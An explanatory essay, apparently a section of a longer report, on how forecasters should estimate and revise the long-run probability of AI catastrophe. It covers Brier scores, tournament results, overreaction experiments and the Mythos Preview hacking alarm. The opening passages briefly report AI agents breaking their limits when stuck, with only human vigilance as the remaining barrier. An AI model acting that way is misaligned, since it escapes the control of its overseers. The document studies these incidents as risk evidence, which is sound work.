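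Rough precursor scores can also help analysts compare incidents. If the same barriers remained in two incidents, an error in the estimated failure rate of those barriers affects both scores equally and doesn't change their ranking. AISI reports that in several of its cases the margin was narrow and depended on human vigilance. An analyst can rank these as more serious than similar cases in which a reliable technical barrier stopped the agent, without knowing the probability of catastrophe for either. Precursors are also far more common than the accidents they could lead to. The NRC identified 292 precursors from 1999 to 2018.

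Until there is a better model of the barriers, a forecaster can use the recurring causes to revise the long-run estimate, just as she can use the speed of AI progress. Suppose she puts the risk of catastrophe by 2100 at 8% if capable agents often break their limits when stuck, and at 2% if they rarely do. If she gives each case a 50% chance, her estimate is 5%. If the July incidents are three times as likely in the first case as in the second, the probability of the first case rises to 75% and her estimate rises to 6.5%. A forecaster who had already given the first case a 90% chance would go only from 7.4% to 7.8%, even though OpenAI calls the breach a "warning shot".

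## How far long-run estimates can be trusted

Every revision starts from an estimate the forecaster already holds, such as the median expert's 5% for an AI catastrophe by 2100. If 5% is badly wrong, her estimate will still be badly wrong after she revises it by the right amount. No such catastrophe has ever happened, so she can't check how earlier forecasts turned out, as a weather forecaster can, and the evidence about these estimates is indirect.

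### Calibration and the Brier score

Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match how often the events happen. If a forecaster is well calibrated, about 30% of the events she puts at 30% will happen. But a calibrated forecast can still be uninformative. Suppose two forecasters answer the same ten questions, and three of the events happen. One gives every event 30%. The other gives 60% to five events, including the three that happen, and 0% to the rest. Both are calibrated, but the second is much more useful for deciding which events to prepare for.

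The Brier score takes both qualities into account. It is the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't:

- 30% for everything: (3 × 0.7² + 7 × 0.3²) / 10 = 0.21
- 60% or 0%: (3 × 0.4² + 2 × 0.6² + 5 × 0²) / 10 = 0.12

Lower Brier scores are better, and someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25. *The Reasoning Under Uncertainty Trap* (2024) gives scores of 0.146 for the combined forecasts of superforecasters and 0.195 for those of regular forecasters. These figures mean little outside their own tournaments, because scores depend on how hard the questions are. Some scorers add the squared differences for "yes" and "no", which doubles the result.

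Short-run forecasting is a real skill. *Forecasting forecaster accuracy*, which analyses two seasons of a geopolitical tournament, finds that people with accurate records tend to stay accurate. It is harder to determine whether this skill extends to rare events decades away.

### Why nobody can score the long-run estimates

Checking a forecaster's calibration at 1% takes many forecasts, and an AI catastrophe by 2100 is a single event. Suppose she gives 1% to each of 100 unrelated events and none of them happens. That result had a 37% chance if the true probability of each event was 1%, and a 90% chance if it was 0.1%. So even a hundred forecasts favour 0.1% over 1% by only about 2.5 to 1.

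Even waiting until 2100 wouldn't help much in judging which estimates are more accurate. If one forecaster gives a 2% chance of catastrophe by then, another gives 10%, and no catastrophe happens, the outcome favours the lower estimate by 0.98/0.90, or about 1.09 to 1. A catastrophe would favour the higher estimate by 5 to 1, but too late for that evidence to be useful. In *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) consider ordinary forecasting tournaments a poor fit for existential risk because feedback is slow and short-run questions that stand in well for long-run outcomes are hard to find.

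### What the forecasters of 2022 got right and wrong

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament was partly an attempt to find out whether short-run accuracy could show whose long-run estimates to believe. It ran from June to October 2022 and is the source of the 2.13% and 12% estimates of AI catastrophe by 2100. Williams, writing with the Forecasting Research Institute, counts 89 superforecasters and 80 experts among the 169 participants. (Hadshar's summary reverses the two numbers.)

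By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities each group had assigned to the AI progress that occurred.

| AI result | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
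| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

Both groups underestimated AI, as the biology experts did when they put the virology result in the 2030s. The superforecasters underestimated it by more. Each of the four results favours the experts' view of AI progress by a factor of between 2 and 4, but a forecaster shouldn't multiply these factors, because all four depend heavily on how fast language models improved.

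The experts were more accurate than the superforecasters on AI, but the two groups were almost equally accurate across the whole set of questions. The most and least accurate groups of participants were 0.18 standard deviations apart, which wasn't statistically significant. On climate technology, the experts made larger errors than the superforecasters. The experts expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 per kilogram in 2024, and the superforecasters expected $4.50, but the actual cost was $7.50. Both groups also expected far more carbon capture from the air than occurred. In these examples, the experts expected faster technical progress than the superforecasters did, so they made smaller errors on AI but larger ones on climate technology.

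Earlier forecasting contests also don't settle which group to trust on AI. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes contests that the machine-learning professor Jacob Steinhardt ran from 2021. Forecasters underestimated progress on the MATH and MMLU benchmarks, then did so again for 2023, and AI experts underestimated it even more. The review *Comparing top forecasters and domain experts* also calls it unclear whether generalists outperform experts in the experts' own field.

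### Simple rules and medians

Individual participants in the 2022 tournament did much better than educated members of the public, but they failed to beat two simple rules, one that predicts no change and one that extends the current trend. The institute explains that many questions concerned unlikely events, which didn't happen, or quantities that change slowly.

The no-change rule's success is a poor reason to use it on catastrophes. Someone who gives an AI catastrophe a probability of zero every year will outscore everyone who gives it 0.2%, until the year one happens. The rule's success does suggest that forecasters should have a good reason before predicting a departure from a trend, and there may have been such a reason for AI in 2022.

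Median forecasts were about one standard deviation more accurate than individual forecasts. There is weak evidence that the medians beat the no-change rule, but they didn't beat trend extrapolation. Medians help because they limit the effect of extreme mistakes. Suppose five people give an event 5%, 10%, 15%, 20% and 60%, and it doesn't happen. The median of 15% has a Brier score of 0.02 (lower is better), while the individual scores average 0.09. If the event does happen, the median scores 0.72 and the individual scores average 0.65, because taking the median discards the 60% forecast, which was the closest to right.

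A median also can't correct an error that most people share. Nearly everyone in the tournament expected slower AI progress than occurred, so combining their forecasts left most of that error in place. If everyone who estimates the risk of catastrophe shared an error, combining their estimates wouldn't remove it either.

### Accuracy and beliefs about catastrophe

In the tournament, participants' short-run accuracy had almost no correlation with their beliefs about long-run risk. The Forecasting Research Institute divided participants into quarters by accuracy and compared their estimates of various risks by 2100. It found no clear pattern across the quarters, and none of the correlations was statistically significant. The comparison therefore gave no reason to prefer one estimate over another, as it would have if the most accurate quarter had clustered around 1% and the least accurate around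 10%.

A good record of predicting when AI systems will reach particular test results doesn't yet show whose catastrophe estimate to believe. Someone who correctly predicted the Olympiad result has earned some trust about the next mathematics result, but their estimate of the probability of catastrophe, whether 20% or 0.1%, needs a separate argument.

Short-run skill may still be useful for long-run questions. The institute correlated short-run accuracy with people's beliefs about 2100, and nobody can yet check how accurate those beliefs are. The test was also fairly weak. The participants were similar in accuracy, only 38 questions had resolved, and even with all 169 people a correlation below about 0.15 wouldn't have been statistically significant. A strong relationship looks unlikely, but the test could easily have missed a modest one.

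The participants who best predicted other participants' answers gave lower probabilities of catastrophe from every source, the Forecasting Research Institute noted when it announced the original results. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) add in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that the people most worried about AI overestimated how worried others were, and made extreme forecasts only about the distant future. The researchers suggest that people may look for evidence that confirms their views when they are less likely to be proved wrong.

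That explanation is plausible, but someone could make the same forecasts for good reasons. If the danger comes from AI far more capable than today's, it makes sense to expect nothing unusual in 2024 but danger in 2070. Skill at guessing what other people think is also only indirect evidence of being right about AI.

### The argument for leaving the numbers out of policy

Narayanan and Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024) that governments shouldn't rely on these estimates at all, though they don't object to forecasting as research. They say a government that restricts people's freedom, for instance by banning downloadable models, owes the public a justification that reasonable people can't simply reject. They consider three ways of providing one.

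One way to estimate long-run AI risk is to use similar past cases, which statisticians call a reference class. An insurer, for example, can estimate a driver's risk from accidents among similar drivers. For AI, forecasters have proposed the extinction of animal species, the industrial revolution and accidents with mass deaths as reference classes. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that none of these shows whether anyone will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

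Another way to estimate the probability is to derive it from a theory. This works for asteroids, because astronomers know how the frequency of impacts falls with size and can calculate how large an impact would have to be to ruin agriculture worldwide. AI risk depends on technology and government, for which no comparable theory exists.

That leaves personal judgement, which a forecaster might defend by pointing to a good record. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that a record of forecasting elections is weak evidence of skill at forecasting such a different event, and that records can't be used to identify people who exaggerate tiny risks. They imagine a perfect forecaster and a rival who gives the same forecasts but never goes below 1%. They calculate that reliably showing the first to be better would take about a hundred million forecasts using a logarithmic score, and about a trillion using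 the Brier score.

They also expect estimates to be too high, because people who believe that AI will transform the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people worried about extinction may be more likely to take up forecasting. Finally, they warn that if officials multiply a guessed probability by billions of deaths, even a 1% chance would seem to justify stopping AI development.

The tournament supports parts of this. Among AI experts, the 75th percentile for extinction by 2100 was 12%, at least 100 times the 25th percentile among superforecasters. A reader quoting the tournament's report in a comment on the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement notes that 42% of the experts had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, where concern about AI catastrophe is common. Only 9% of superforecasters had, so this explanation fits the experts much better.

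Another comment there says that when the researchers asked the public for odds instead of percentages, estimates of extinction risk fell by a factor of a million. Answers that depend this much on wording can hardly be treated as measurements. An institute employee replied that experts and superforecasters were probably less susceptible to this effect, but this was a personal opinion.

### How good the argument is

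The calculation about forecasting records is much less discouraging when both forecasters answer the same questions. Narayanan and Kapoor assume that they answer different ones, so most of the difference in their scores comes from luck in which questions each received. On shared questions, their scores differ only for events with a true probability below 1%. Repeating the calculation on that basis gives about 100,000 questions with either score, of which only about 1,000 would concern such events. That is still a lot, but a large forecasting project could collect that many and find out who exaggerates small risks in general, though not who is right about AI.

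Their argument about scoring rules also needs a correction. They say that forecasters with a wide range of estimates have an incentive to report the high end, because a logarithmic score penalizes a forecaster without limit for giving almost no chance to something that happens. But they acknowledge in a footnote that the best answer is the mean of the range, which is the right probability to report even when it is higher than most of the range.

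Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that there is much evidence that could change people's minds about AI risk. The sceptics of 2023 had already named some, since their median estimate would rise tenfold if METR found that models could survive and acquire resources in the wild. If one must use any estimates, the essay recommends the superforecasters', arguing that domain experts usually do worse. Accuracy results published a year later do not support that preference in general, and the results on AI questions favour the domain experts.

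The most important reply is that governments can't avoid making a judgement about the risk. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend policies that would help even if the risk were negligible. In a comment on their essay, Englander asks why policies shouldn't also have to work if the risk is high. The essay's claim that restricting AI development would probably increase existential risk is itself a forecast, made with the same lack of reference classes and theory.

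Narayanan and Kapoor argue that the burden of proof lies with whoever wants to restrict freedom. This is a reasonable principle for a ban, and they are right that it would be hard to justify a burdensome ban because a panel's median was 5% rather than 0.5%. The principle is much less persuasive for measures that restrict very little, such as paying for more tests or requiring companies to report incidents. For those, a government can use a rough estimate as one consideration among several.

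### What forecasters can do instead

Forecasters can make their estimates easier to check by attaching them to questions that resolve sooner. Narayanan and Kapoor accept forecasts of AI milestones, though they warn that exam-style benchmarks are weak evidence of real-world effects. In late 2025, the median expert on the LEAP panel predicted that the best score on the hard problems of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark, would be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed.

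The forecast was clearly too low, but the result is weaker evidence of ability than the percentages suggest. A reader pointed out that the set had 15 problems. GPT-5.2 solved five, and earlier models had solved three between them. Questions about harm would be more relevant to catastrophe. One example is how much money companies lose each year to attacks by AI agents.

More of the 2022 questions will resolve in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists. The experts gave this a 9% chance and the superforecasters 1%. A yes would favour the experts by 9 to 1, while a no would favour the superforecasters by only 1.09 to 1. The institute also plans to check whether people who forecast well over five to eight years have different views on long-run risk.

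Some errors in long-run estimates can be found before the outcome is known. Williams reports that the tournament's experts gave higher overall risks from engineered pathogens than the superforecasters did, but that the two groups gave fairly similar answers about specific routes, such as laboratory escapes and bioweapons. The experts may have had other routes in mind. If not, at least one group's overall estimate is inconsistent with its answers about specific routes, and asking its members to reconcile them would improve the estimate.

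A range is also more informative than a single number. Bates, in *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, puts the risk of a catastrophe from out-of-control AI at about 1.6%, but he argues that a mean is misleading when the uncertainty covers several orders of magnitude and prefers to show the whole distribution. A decision about one policy still requires the mean, so it is best to publish both and explain what would have to be true for the risk to be at each end of the range.

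Conditional forecasts can also specify in advance what would count against an estimate. Suppose a forecaster puts the long-run risk from AI at 5% and sees a 40% chance that AI will cause an event with at least 50 deaths by 2030. She commits to raise her estimate to 8% if that happens and lower it to 3% if it doesn't. Weighted by their probabilities, the two figures average to her current 5%.

She can check her general judgement in a similar way by giving 90% ranges for ten milestones. If her ranges are sound and the errors are independent, three or more of the ten results will fall outside them only about 7% of the time. If three or more do, she should widen her other ranges too, including the one for catastrophe.

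### How much an uncertain estimate should move

An unreliable estimate may need to change only a little when new evidence arrives, depending on what the forecaster is uncertain about. The forecaster who moved from 5% to 6.5% after the July incidents had given even odds to a safer case, with a 2% risk, and a more dangerous one, with an 8% risk. Suppose two other people also start at 5% with even odds, but one thinks the two risks are closer together and the other thinks they are further apart. A test result that is three times as probable in the dangerous case as in the safer one raises the probability of the dangerous case from 50% to 75% for all three, but their overall estimates rise more the further apart the two risks are.

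| Risk in the safer case | Risk in the dangerous case | Estimate before | Estimate after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | 6% | 5% | 5.5% |
| 2% | 8% | 5% | 6.5% |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 5% | 7.5% |

The revision is the gap between the two cases multiplied by the rise in the probability of the dangerous case. In the last row, that is 9.8 × 0.25, or about 2.5 percentage points. The person in the first row, whose estimate is firmer, should move by only half a point, although all three agree about what the result shows. A forecaster who publishes only "5%" leaves out what readers need to predict how she would respond to the result.

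Doubt about the test has the opposite effect. Suppose a relevant test had a 60% chance of giving this result in the dangerous case and a 20% chance in the safer one. The person in the last row now thinks there is a 40% chance that the test is irrelevant, in which case the result had a 40% chance either way. The probability of the result becomes 0.6 × 60% + 0.4 × 40% = 52% in the dangerous case and 0.6 × 20% + 0.4 × 40% = 28% in the safer one. The likelihood ratio falls from 3 to about 1.9, and the estimate rises to 6.5% instead of 7.5%.

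The test result also has to help distinguish the cases. If 0.1% and 9.9% differ mainly because of whether governments step in before AI becomes dangerous, a high score in virology or hacking is weak evidence about which case is true. The estimate would stay near 5% and just as uncertain, but news about how governments respond to incidents could change it a lot.

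## Overreacting to a result and discounting it

A forecaster overreacts to a result when she revises her estimate by more than Bayes' rule gives, and discounts it when she revises by less. How alarmed she sounds is a poor guide to either error. If a frightening result has a likelihood ratio of 1.06, she is right to move only from 10% to 10.5%, though she may look complacent. If the likelihood ratio is 10, she should move from 10% to 53%, so a forecaster who stops at 40% has discounted the result, even though she may sound alarmed.

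The size of the error can be written as a weight, *w*, on the evidence:

log(odds after) = log(odds before) + *w* × log(likelihood ratio)

A rational forecaster has a *w* of 1. Suppose a result has a likelihood ratio of 1.5, which should move an estimate from 10% to 14%. A *w* of 2 moves it to 20%, and a *w* of 0.5 moves it only to 12%.

### Experiments where the right answer is known

Nobody knows the true likelihood ratio of an AI test result, so researchers have studied these errors with coins and cards, where they can calculate how much an estimate should change.

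The early experiments mostly found discounting. In the 1968 chapter *Conservatism in human information processing*, Edwards estimates that people need two to five observations to change their minds as much as one observation should. If each observation has a likelihood ratio of 2, three of them should move an estimate from 10% to 47%. Someone who needs three observations to move as far as one should move them would only reach 18%. Edwards thought people understood each observation well enough but were bad at combining them.

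Phillips and Edwards (1966), in *Conservatism in a simple probability inference task*, found that people came closer to the correct revision as each piece of evidence became less informative. Most later researchers kept to fairly strong evidence, but Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2021), in *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*, tested a much wider range. They told 500 people that a computer had picked a green or a purple deck of cards, with equal probability. Each person knew how many diamonds and spades each deck contained, saw one card from the chosen deck and estimated the probability of each deck. If 60% of the green deck and 40% of the purple deck were diamonds, seeing a diamond should move the probability of green from 50% to 60%.

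The researchers used 16 strengths of evidence, from almost worthless to a likelihood ratio of about 20. People overreacted to cards that should have moved them to less than 64% (a likelihood ratio of about 1.8) and underreacted to stronger ones. They treated the weakest cards as about twice as strong as they were. On average, their answers fitted this formula, with natural logarithms:

perceived log(likelihood ratio) = 0.88 × (true log(likelihood ratio))^0.76

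The table applies the formula to a forecaster who starts at 10%. This is an extrapolation, because everyone in the experiment started at 50%.

| True likelihood ratio | Treated as | Correct estimate | Estimate under the formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.05 | 1.09 | 10.4% | 10.8% |
| 1.5 | 1.56 | 14% | 15% |
| 3 | 2.6 | 25% | 22% |
| 10 | 5.3 | 53% | 37% |

Overreacting to one weak result does little harm, but the errors add up for someone who follows the news. Twenty independent results that point the same way, each with a likelihood ratio of 1.05, should raise her estimate from 10% to 23%. If she revised it after each result according to the formula, she would reach 40%. She might make the opposite mistake with a yearly summary, because Augenblick and colleagues also found that people who saw three cards at once gave too little weight to the number of cards.

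When participants could pay for cards, they bought too many weak ones and too few strong ones. A forecaster makes a similar mistake if she reads every new benchmark score but never reads the one good laboratory trial.

People with money at stake also make these errors. Prices in a sports-betting market and of stock-index options moved too much when the outcome was far off and too little when it was close. This fits the card experiment, because news about a distant outcome is usually weak evidence. The pattern suggests that overreaction is the greater danger for an estimate about 2100, though the options ran for months, not decades.

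### Why a demonstration can outweigh a long record

The strength of evidence is how extreme it looks, and its weight is how much of it there is. Tversky (1990), in *Decision Under Conflict*, reports experiments with Dale Griffin on how people combine the two. In one, people knew that a coin landed on one side 60% of the time and had to judge whether that side was heads or tails. Each head multiplies the odds of a heads bias by 0.6/0.4, or 1.5, and each tail divides them by 1.5, so only the number of heads minus the number of tails affects the odds.

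| Spins | Heads | Correct probability of a heads bias | Median answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 77% | 85% |
| 17 | 10 | 77% | 59.5% |
| 5 | 5 | 88% | 92.5% |
| 33 | 19 | 88% | 60% |

Three heads in three coin flips look much more impressive than ten in 17, but the two results are equally good evidence. People judged mostly by the proportion of heads, so they overreacted to short, extreme runs and discounted long, uneven ones. This also explains why Edwards, who gave people a lot of moderate evidence, mostly found that they discounted it.

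A dramatic demonstration of an AI model is like the run of three heads. Claude Mythos Preview took over an entire simulated network, which is an extreme result, but it did so in only 3 of 10 attempts on one network. A long, dull series is more like the 33 spins. Suppose that losses to cyberattacks exceed the forecast in 19 of 33 months, and that this happens in 60% of months if AI is making attacks worse and 40% if it isn't. If the months are independent, someone who started at even odds should now be 88% sure that AI is making attacks worse. Most people would probably just see losses above forecast one month and below it the next. Griffin adds in *Intuitive Judgment and the Evaluation of Evidence* that vivid events come to mind more easily than dull ones, so people who rely on memory instead of counting will give them too much weight.

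Low starting estimates seem to make overreaction worse. Griffin and Tversky told 40 students how common each type of bias was before showing them ten spins of a coin. When only one coin in ten favoured heads, seven heads should have raised the probability that the coin favoured heads to 36%, but the median answer was 60%. Someone with a low estimate of catastrophe may likewise give a striking result too much weight relative to her earlier reasons for thinking catastrophe unlikely. The error also occurred in the other direction. When nine coins in ten favoured heads, five heads in ten spins were no evidence either way, so the answer should have stayed at 90%, but the median fell to 60%.

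People also pay too little attention to the alternative hypothesis. Another 50 students saw seven heads in 12 spins of a coin and estimated the probability that it was one that lands on heads 60% of the time. When the alternative was a coin that lands on heads 50% of the time, the sample was almost useless. The correct answer was 54%, and the students' median was 55%. When the alternative was 25%, the correct answer was 95%, but their median was 65%. They had mostly asked how well the spins fitted the 60% coin. A forecaster with the same habit would ask only whether a hacking result fits a dangerous future, when she also needs to ask how likely that result would be in a safe future.

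### Testing a record of revisions

Outside the laboratory, nobody can compare a revision with the correct one. But a forecaster's revisions also have to be consistent with one another, and this can be checked without knowing what any piece of evidence was worth. Augenblick and Rabin (2019), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating*, define two quantities for a series of probabilities:

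- Movement is the sum of the squared revisions.
- Uncertainty is *p*(1 − *p*), which is largest at 50% and zero at 0% and 100%.

For a rational forecaster, the expected movement in her beliefs equals the expected fall in her uncertainty. If she keeps changing her mind, she should on average be getting closer to knowing the answer.

The proof takes one line of algebra. For a revision from *p* to *q*, movement minus the fall in uncertainty is

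(*q* − *p*)² − [*p*(1 − *p*) − *q*(1 − *q*)] = (2*p* − 1)(*p* − *q*)

Since a rational forecaster's expected revision is zero, *p* − *q* averages zero, and so does the whole expression.

For example, the chance of getting two heads in two coin tosses starts at 25%. It rises to 50% if the first toss is heads, and the second toss then moves it to 100% or 0%. If the first toss is tails, it falls to 0% and stays there. Movement, the sum of the squared changes in probability, is 5/16 if the first toss is heads and 1/16 if it is tails, which averages 3/16. This equals the uncertainty at the start, 0.25 × 0.75.

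Now take a forecaster whose estimate of catastrophe goes from 5% to 15%, then to 6%, 14% and back to 5% as results come in. Her movement is

0.10² + 0.09² + 0.08² + 0.09² = 0.0326

Her uncertainty is 0.0475, the same as at the start, which is a sign of overreaction. She may have taken each result too seriously and then corrected herself when the next one came in.

It could also be bad luck. The rule holds only on average, and a rational forecaster will sometimes get strong evidence in one direction and then equally strong evidence in the other. At 5%, her expected total movement until the question is settled is 0.0475, and her movement so far is still below that. A rational forecaster who starts at 5% has at most a 5% chance of total movement above 0.0475/0.05, or 0.95. This forecaster would have to repeat her whole cycle about 29 times to reach that.

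Too little movement is even harder to detect in one series. A sceptic whose estimate falls slightly every quiet year will show almost no movement and may still be rational. Augenblick and Rabin recommend their main test only for sets of forecasts with a total movement of at least 3, which would take about 92 series like the one above. Pooling forecasters helps less than it seems to if they are all reacting to the same AI results.

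Testing a forecaster on questions that resolve quickly is more practical. In a geopolitical tournament with over 3,000 forecasters and nearly 300 events, Augenblick and Rabin found 20% more movement in the forecasts than the fall in uncertainty justified. People whose forecasts moved a lot on one event tended to move a lot on others, so overreaction seems to be partly a personal habit. If a forecaster's short-run record shows 20% too much movement, she has some reason to shrink her revisions to long-run estimates too.

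### The alarm over Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026, the Federal Reserve and the US Treasury called the heads of the country's largest banks to a meeting about Anthropic's model Mythos Preview. Anthropic had just announced that the model was exceptionally good at finding weaknesses in software. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos Is Striking Fear Into The Heart Of Banks* reports the company's claim that the model had found thousands of severe weaknesses, some decades old. Anthropic gave access only to selected organisations so that they could fix their systems.

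The News International's *Global banking crisis ahead?* quotes Andrew Bailey, governor of the Bank of England, calling the model "a very serious challenge for all of us". Canada's finance minister called it an unknown threat. But Deutsche Bank's chief executive said it was no cause for panic, though banks should consider it in their daily risk management, according to Bug.hr's *Uzbuna među europskim i svjetskim regulatorima zbog Anthropica*.

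Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longstanding critic of claims about AI, gave three reasons to think that Anthropic's announcement was overblown in a post on 9 April (listed in AIFans' *Gary Marcus*). He returned to the subject in May, when METR added Mythos Preview to its time-horizon chart and some forecasters worried that the model had "broken" the measurement tools (ClawdBytes, *The Great Benchmark Freakout*, 2026). According to PulseAugur's *Gary Marcus*, he objected that succeeding half the time is a low bar, that the gains may come partly from adding symbolic tools (conventional software that follows explicit rules) and not from larger models, and that software tasks don't measure general ability.

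The objection that 50% success is a low bar is partly right. METR estimated Mythos Preview's time horizon at 16 hours or more for 50% success but only about 3 hours for 80%. Anyone who took the chart to mean that the model could reliably do two days' work was overreacting. But the 80% record was 1.5 hours a few weeks earlier, so progress was also rapid by the stricter standard. An attacker who can retry may not need 80% reliability.

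The point about tools matters for predicting future progress, since gains from better tools may run out at a different time than gains from larger models. It matters much less to a bank, because an attacker would use the model and its tools together. Marcus is right that software tasks don't measure general ability, which is a good reason not to treat the chart as evidence that AI can do everything. But his point is a weaker reply to the banks, which were worried about software.

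Later results mostly support the people who took Mythos Preview's hacking ability seriously. GPT-5.5 did about as well within weeks, a newer checkpoint of Mythos Preview completed the range that the earlier one had not, and two later OpenAI models solved AISI's harder network. Restricting access also gained only a little time. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Launches Mythos-Class Models After Developing Safeguards* (2026) reports that Anthropic launched two models of the same class on 9 June, with safeguards against misuse.

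None of this confirms the predictions of financial disruption, and even a quiet year for the banks wouldn't refute them, because the warnings were meant to get banks to fix their systems. Officials didn't publish probabilities, so it is also hard to say whether they overreacted. Strong language in April evidently didn't rule out a slow response. *The Fed rang the alarm about Anthropic's Mythos AI* (2026) reports that the Fed itself had no access to the model for at least three months after the meeting, while other institutions began fixing their weaknesses.

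The alarm and Marcus's scepticism also conflicted less than they seemed to, because a model can urgently concern a bank and still barely change the long-run risk estimate of a forecaster who expected it.

### Moving the standard after a test

A common way to discount a result is to decide afterwards that the test never mattered. A sceptic says she will worry when a model can answer expert virology questions, and when one does, she says only laboratory work counts. Each dismissal can sound sensible, but their combined effect may be large. If four results each deserve a likelihood ratio of 1.3, after allowing for overlap, they should move an estimate from 5% to 13%, but someone who dismisses each of them will stay at 5%.

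Griffin describes how easily people do this without noticing. The psychologists Marks and Kammann ran 35 experiments on "remote viewing", the supposed ability to see distant places. The judges felt sure they could match the descriptions to the right places, but the results were never statistically significant. A person who visited a place with a description in mind noticed the details that fitted and ignored the others. Griffin says this is why scientists set the standard for success before they collect data.

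Changing the standard after a result is sometimes right, because the result can reveal a fault in the test. For example, a badly configured router in AISI's harder network let the models skip a stage. A forecaster can check her own objection by imagining the opposite result. If a failure would have lowered her estimate, she should raise it after a pass, because the revisions she expects before a test should average zero. If she says the test was too easy, she has to accept that a failure would have been strong evidence that the model lacked the ability.

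Griffin allows that when a theory explains many findings, scientists should be slow to abandon it over one contrary result. That defence does little to help either side of the debate about AI catastrophe, because nobody there has a theory that explains so much.

### Dismissing a result because of who reported it

Anthropic had a commercial interest in Mythos Preview seeming powerful. Philenews' *AI Mythos* reports that some experts attribute part of the public discussion to the publicity that surrounds any new model. This is a good reason to give the company's claims less weight, but seldom to ignore them.

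The likelihood ratio depends on how often the company would make the claim if it were false. Suppose a forecaster gives a 30% chance that a new model is far better at hacking than any before it. She thinks the company would announce this 90% of the time if it were true and 30% of the time if it weren't. The likelihood ratio is 3, so the announcement should raise her estimate to 56%. Her estimate should stay the same only if the company were equally likely to make the announcement either way.

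An independent test makes the company's motives much less important. Philenews notes that AISI found Mythos Preview a clear advance on earlier models, particularly in multi-step attacks, though not dramatically better in every category. Anyone who still dismissed the company's claims as marketing had to explain why a government institute had found something similar. Commercial interest can also make some claims more believable. A company has little to gain from inventing a report that its own models broke into real organisations.

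Critics have interests too, including their reputations for being sceptical or for having warned early. A forecaster who discounts companies' claims because of their interests, but accepts every critic's claims at face value, is selecting evidence by the conclusion it supports.

### What a forecasting panel changed in nine months

The LEAP panel is a rare record of how the same people revised their views over a period with many AI results. In its eighth wave, from 20 April to 11 May 2026, it repeated a question from the summer of 2025 about AI's impact on society by 2040. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports the answers on the Technological Richter Scale, a ten-point scale on which credit cards are at level 7, electricity at 8, agriculture at 9 and the rise of humans at 10.

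| Average expected level | Summer 2025 | Spring 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 | +0.20 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 | +0.39 |
| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 | +0.07 |

The expert and superforecaster figures come from 264 people who answered both times. A change of a fifth of a level may be correct, even though it looks small after nine months of fast AI progress. Anyone who in 2025 expected that progress had already included it in their forecast, and one more year of fast progress is only weak evidence about the world in 2040.

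The panel's forecasts of METR's time horizon are better evidence of underreaction. Participants predicted the longest software task that any model would complete with 80% success by the end of 2026. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened, and the median forecast was 3.4 hours for experts, 3.5 for superforecasters and 3 for the public. On 8 May, with the survey still open, METR published an estimate of 3 hours and 6 minutes for Mythos Preview. The record had already passed the public's forecast and risen by more than four fifths of the amount the experts expected by December.

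These forecasts were also well below the existing trend. AISI had calculated from METR's data that the time horizon was doubling every 4.2 months, which would have taken it from 1.5 hours to about 6 hours by the end of the year. The experts' median implies a doubling about every 7 months. Anthropic had announced Mythos Preview almost two weeks before the survey opened, so participants could have known that there was a stronger model that had not yet been measured.

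A low forecast doesn't by itself show underreaction, though. The participants may have had reasons to expect a slowdown, and one unusually good model can make a sensible forecast look bad. To show underreaction, the institute would need the same people's earlier forecasts of the same quantity and evidence that they had since revised those forecasts too little.

Although the averages moved only slightly, the individual answers on the impact question may also show the opposite error, overreaction. 15% of participants raised their expected level by more than one point and 11% lowered it by more than one. These changes alone bring the average squared revision to at least 0.26. Augenblick and Rabin show that when people forecast a quantity instead of a yes or no, the expected squared revision should equal the expected fall in variance. A forecast split equally between levels 7, 8 and 9 has a variance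 of 0.67, so a fall of 0.26 would remove more than a third of it. That is a lot to learn in nine months about a question that won't resolve until 2040. Some of the large changes are probably noise from people who forgot their first answer and made up a new one.

A panel can therefore revise too slowly as a group while many of its members revise too much. The institute could distinguish these errors by repeating the question. If the group averages keep rising by similar amounts each time, the members could have predicted the direction of their revisions and should have made more of the change at the start.

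## Acting on a result before the long-run estimate is settled

A test result can justify an expensive safety measure even if it hardly moves the long-run estimate. The size of the revision depends on the likelihood ratio. Whether to act also depends on what the measure costs, how well it works and how much harm it could prevent. A simple rule is to act if

*p* × effectiveness × loss > cost

where *p* is the probability of the harm without the measure, and effectiveness is the share of that risk the measure removes. Suppose a measure costs $2 billion and would remove 80% of the risk of an event that does $1 trillion of damage. It is worth its cost if *p* is above

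$2 billion / (0.8 × $1 trillion) = 0.25%

| Estimate | Expected loss prevented | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | $1.6 billion | Don't act |
| 0.3% | $2.4 billion | Act |

A result with a likelihood ratio of 1.5 moves the estimate from 0.2% to 0.3% and reverses the decision. Someone who starts at 5% would already want the measure, so a result that raised her estimate to 15% would not change her decision, even though the revision is much larger.

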